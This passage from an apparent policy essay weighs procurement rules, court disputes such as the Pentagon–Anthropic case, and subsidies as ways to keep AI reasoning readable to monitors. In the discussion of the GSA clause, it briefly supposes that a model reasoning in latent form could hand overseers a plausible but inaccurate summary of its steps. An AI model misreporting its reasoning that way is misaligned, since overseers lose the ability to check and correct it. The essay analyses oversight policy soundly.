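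Even meeting C2 could reduce performance. In 1984 an IBM security product, RACF, reached only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system down too much. A competing product included it and got C2, so at least one supplier accepted a slowdown that IBM, a larger rival, had refused.

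Some of the work suppliers did for evaluators had no effect on design. Evaluators insisted on detailed design documents, so suppliers hired people to write ones that their own engineers didn't use. AI developers could respond to a monitorability requirement the same way.

The scheme ended partly because other countries had set up their own, so suppliers had to pass several evaluations. An international standard, the Common Criteria, replaced it from 1999. Researchers who looked for security flaws then found that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American body that had taken over the work decided that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner concludes that the government was too small a market to fundamentally change how suppliers built their products.

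The timing of a requirement for readable reasoning may therefore matter a great deal. Most frontier models still reason in text, so a government that imposed the requirement now would be asking for something close to the standard product, as it did with C2. If developers moved to latent reasoning first, a readable model would become a special product with few buyers, like the A1 systems.

### What governments ask of AI suppliers

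The American rule that comes closest to requiring readable reasoning is a draft. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for buying AI. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require any system that uses reasoning, retrieval or agents to provide a summary of the steps between input and output. The summary would cover the main actions and decision points, any choice between models and the reason for it, and the sources consulted.

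A developer could meet this requirement without giving anyone the original reasoning, which reduces the temptation to train that reasoning to look good. But the clause doesn't test whether a summary is accurate. A model that reasoned mostly in internal numbers could list the files it opened and give a plausible explanation for each decision. A strict official might object that nobody could honestly summarise reasoning that nobody could read, and the clause would then favour readable designs, but its wording neither requires nor rules out that interpretation.

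Several other provisions could help an agency notice a loss of monitorability:

- On request, the supplier would provide existing documents, such as system cards, and information about how the system makes decisions.
- It would give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened safety guardrails.
- Before replacing a model with a major new version, it would make reasonable efforts to let the government try both for 30 days.
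- The government could run its own automated tests, including safety tests, and keep the questions secret.

None of these sets a limit on depth or a minimum monitorability score. The notice requirement might not cover a model whose reasoning had become harder to read, since a developer could argue that its guardrails were as strong as before. The draft also restricts when the supplier's staff can look at government data, including logs. This protects confidential information but would make it harder for the developer to investigate suspicious reasoning, so agencies would have to do more monitoring themselves.

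GSA hasn't imposed this version on suppliers. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that the agency postponed it in March and extended the comment period. In June GSA proposed a narrower clause, which covers only large language models that process government data and exempts those built into common products such as word processors. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), suppliers would not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, and those secrets could include the number of loops in a model.

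The June version requires the main contractor to pass on separate terms to the company that trained the model. This could make a future requirement more effective, because an agency that bought a chatbot through a reseller could still place duties on the developer, the only company able to change the architecture.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the policy behind these clauses. Its memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the effects of high-impact AI, and the March draft would require suppliers to provide the information needed for these assessments. Crowell & Moring explain that guidance from December 2025 adds documentation and disclosure duties as part of a policy against "ideological biases" in AI. Although that policy has a different purpose, an agency could use such documents to ask about monitorability.

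European public buyers can use the EU's voluntary model contract clauses. Under the March 2025 version, suppliers of high-risk systems provide technical documentation, automatic logs and help in explaining particular results. The logs and explanations don't guarantee that a system's reasoning is readable. In the UK, central government departments have to publish records about algorithmic tools that significantly influence public decisions, and the standard template has a field for the model's architecture. A department that used a commercial chatbot could probably fill it in with "large language model", and readers wouldn't learn from that how much hidden reasoning the design allowed.

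### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments can also use their purchasing power against limits that developers put on their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

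The two sides couldn't agree, and in March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws and stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. GSA's first draft clause, published the same week, would have let the government use AI for any lawful purpose and barred systems from refusing requests because of their supplier's policies, though it didn't require suppliers to retrain their models. The June version no longer includes the broad licence.

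The department argues that it can't depend on a supplier that decides which lawful missions a model will support. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld one of the designations two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised functions. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

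Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile foreign actors, that the department skipped the required notice, and that the designation was retaliation for the company's statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't a supply chain risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in California had struck down the other designation. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no clear basis to believe the company would sabotage its model.

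Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing of the case decided in September, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court doesn't seem to have decided on the request by early December. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling keeps Claude out of Defense Department work but not out of the rest of the federal government.

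The dispute is about which tasks a model will perform, and neither side has objected to readable reasoning. A department that fears hidden changes to a model's behaviour has a reason to want a model whose reasoning it can check. But officials could object to a monitor that blocks suspicious actions if the developer controlled it and it stopped a military AI agent in the middle of a task, just as they objected to Claude's restrictions. They would have less to fear from a monitor they controlled themselves.

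Developers may also become less willing to warn the public about the dangers of AI. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's statements about the threats frontier models pose. If such statements can be used to justify excluding a supplier, companies have a reason to publish fewer of them, including warnings about monitorability.

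The designation threatened the $200 million contract and also affected Claude's use by other defence suppliers. Anthropic still kept both restrictions. A large and determined customer failed to get a frontier developer to change its terms, but one case can't establish a rule, and Anthropic may be unusually committed to these restrictions.

### The case for catalytic regulation

If government purchases are too small to cover the cost of a readable design, subsidies could make up the difference. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026), a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes rewards for safer AI, including tax credits, preferences in public purchasing and awards.

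Arbel assumes that American politicians will accept rewards more readily than mandates. This was plausible in April 2026, when Arbel was writing, because the White House was treating AI mainly as a contest with China. Since then, members of Congress from both parties have proposed compulsory verification, so mandates seem more likely to pass than they did then. Rewards may still be easier to pass, because companies rarely lobby against receiving money.

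Arbel also claims that developers have plenty of money but spend too little of it on safety. By Arbel's account, OpenAI gave its safety team only 1 to 2% of its computing power instead of the promised 20%. A tax credit modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 could influence which project a research director funds next. The act gave drug companies a credit for rare-disease research, which they could already afford but expected little profit from. Hundreds of treatments won approval in the following decades.

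A tax credit for safety research also pays for work that companies had already planned. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on safety research, and a 25% credit leads it to spend $450 million. The government pays $112.5 million for $50 million of new research. If the credit covered only spending above the previous level, the same increase would cost the government $12.5 million. The US research credit uses a baseline for this reason. But a developer could get around the baseline by relabelling other research as safety work.

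Subsidizing safety research requires distinguishing it from capability research. Arbel acknowledges that this is hard, since many safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. He would rely on audits, and argues that companies would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies into capability research. But a company doesn't need to divert any money if it can claim the credit for capability research it was going to do anyway. For instance, training that makes a coding model follow instructions better could reasonably count as either safety or capability research.

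The case for the credit also depends on research leading to safer products, but a developer could collect the credit, publish excellent papers on monitorability and still sell an opaque model. To change the developer's choice in the worked example by itself, the credit would have to cover 87.5% of the readable design's extra cost of $200 million a year. The orphan drug credit originally covered 50% of the cost of clinical tests and now covers 25%. A 50% credit would give the developer $100 million, and the government would still need to offer $375 million in extra sales to provide the other $75 million.

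Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Usage Credit" avoids some of these problems because it rewards the product. Customers who use a certified system would get a tax reduction of perhaps 10% of what they spend on it. Possible certification criteria include the "interpretability of core reasoning", so this is one of the few proposed incentives that would directly reward an interpretable design. It would also reach foreign developers who sell to Americans.

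If certification required readable reasoning and the developer could raise its prices by the full value of the credit, it would gain the $175 million it needs on $1.75 billion in yearly sales. Taxpayers would pay the same amount to spare other people an expected $225 million a year in accident losses. That would be a reasonable bargain, but the government would also have to pay the credit on sales of models whose reasoning would have been readable without it. A credit tied to test results would have the same weaknesses as a minimum monitorability score.

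Arbel suggests a presidential medal for safety research, hoping that prestige will add to the financial incentives. He points to a US workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. However, workplaces generally need a good safety record to join, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the programme improves safety. A medal would cost almost nothing and might help a company recruit researchers, who already compete for recognition, but it probably wouldn't persuade the company to give up $175 million a year.

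Governments could also offer a prize for a specific result, such as a cheap method of reading latent reasoning. The winner would have to publish the method so other developers could use it. Prizes suit problems whose solutions judges can recognise, but judges might struggle to tell whether such a method worked on models larger than those they had tested.

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. Several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion this way for pneumococcal vaccines, which drug companies then supplied. A government could similarly promise to spend, say, $875 million a year on a frontier model that passed agreed monitorability tests. It would pay nothing if no model passed. But developers would have to believe the promise would outlast an election, because they choose an architecture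 long before they have a finished model to sell.
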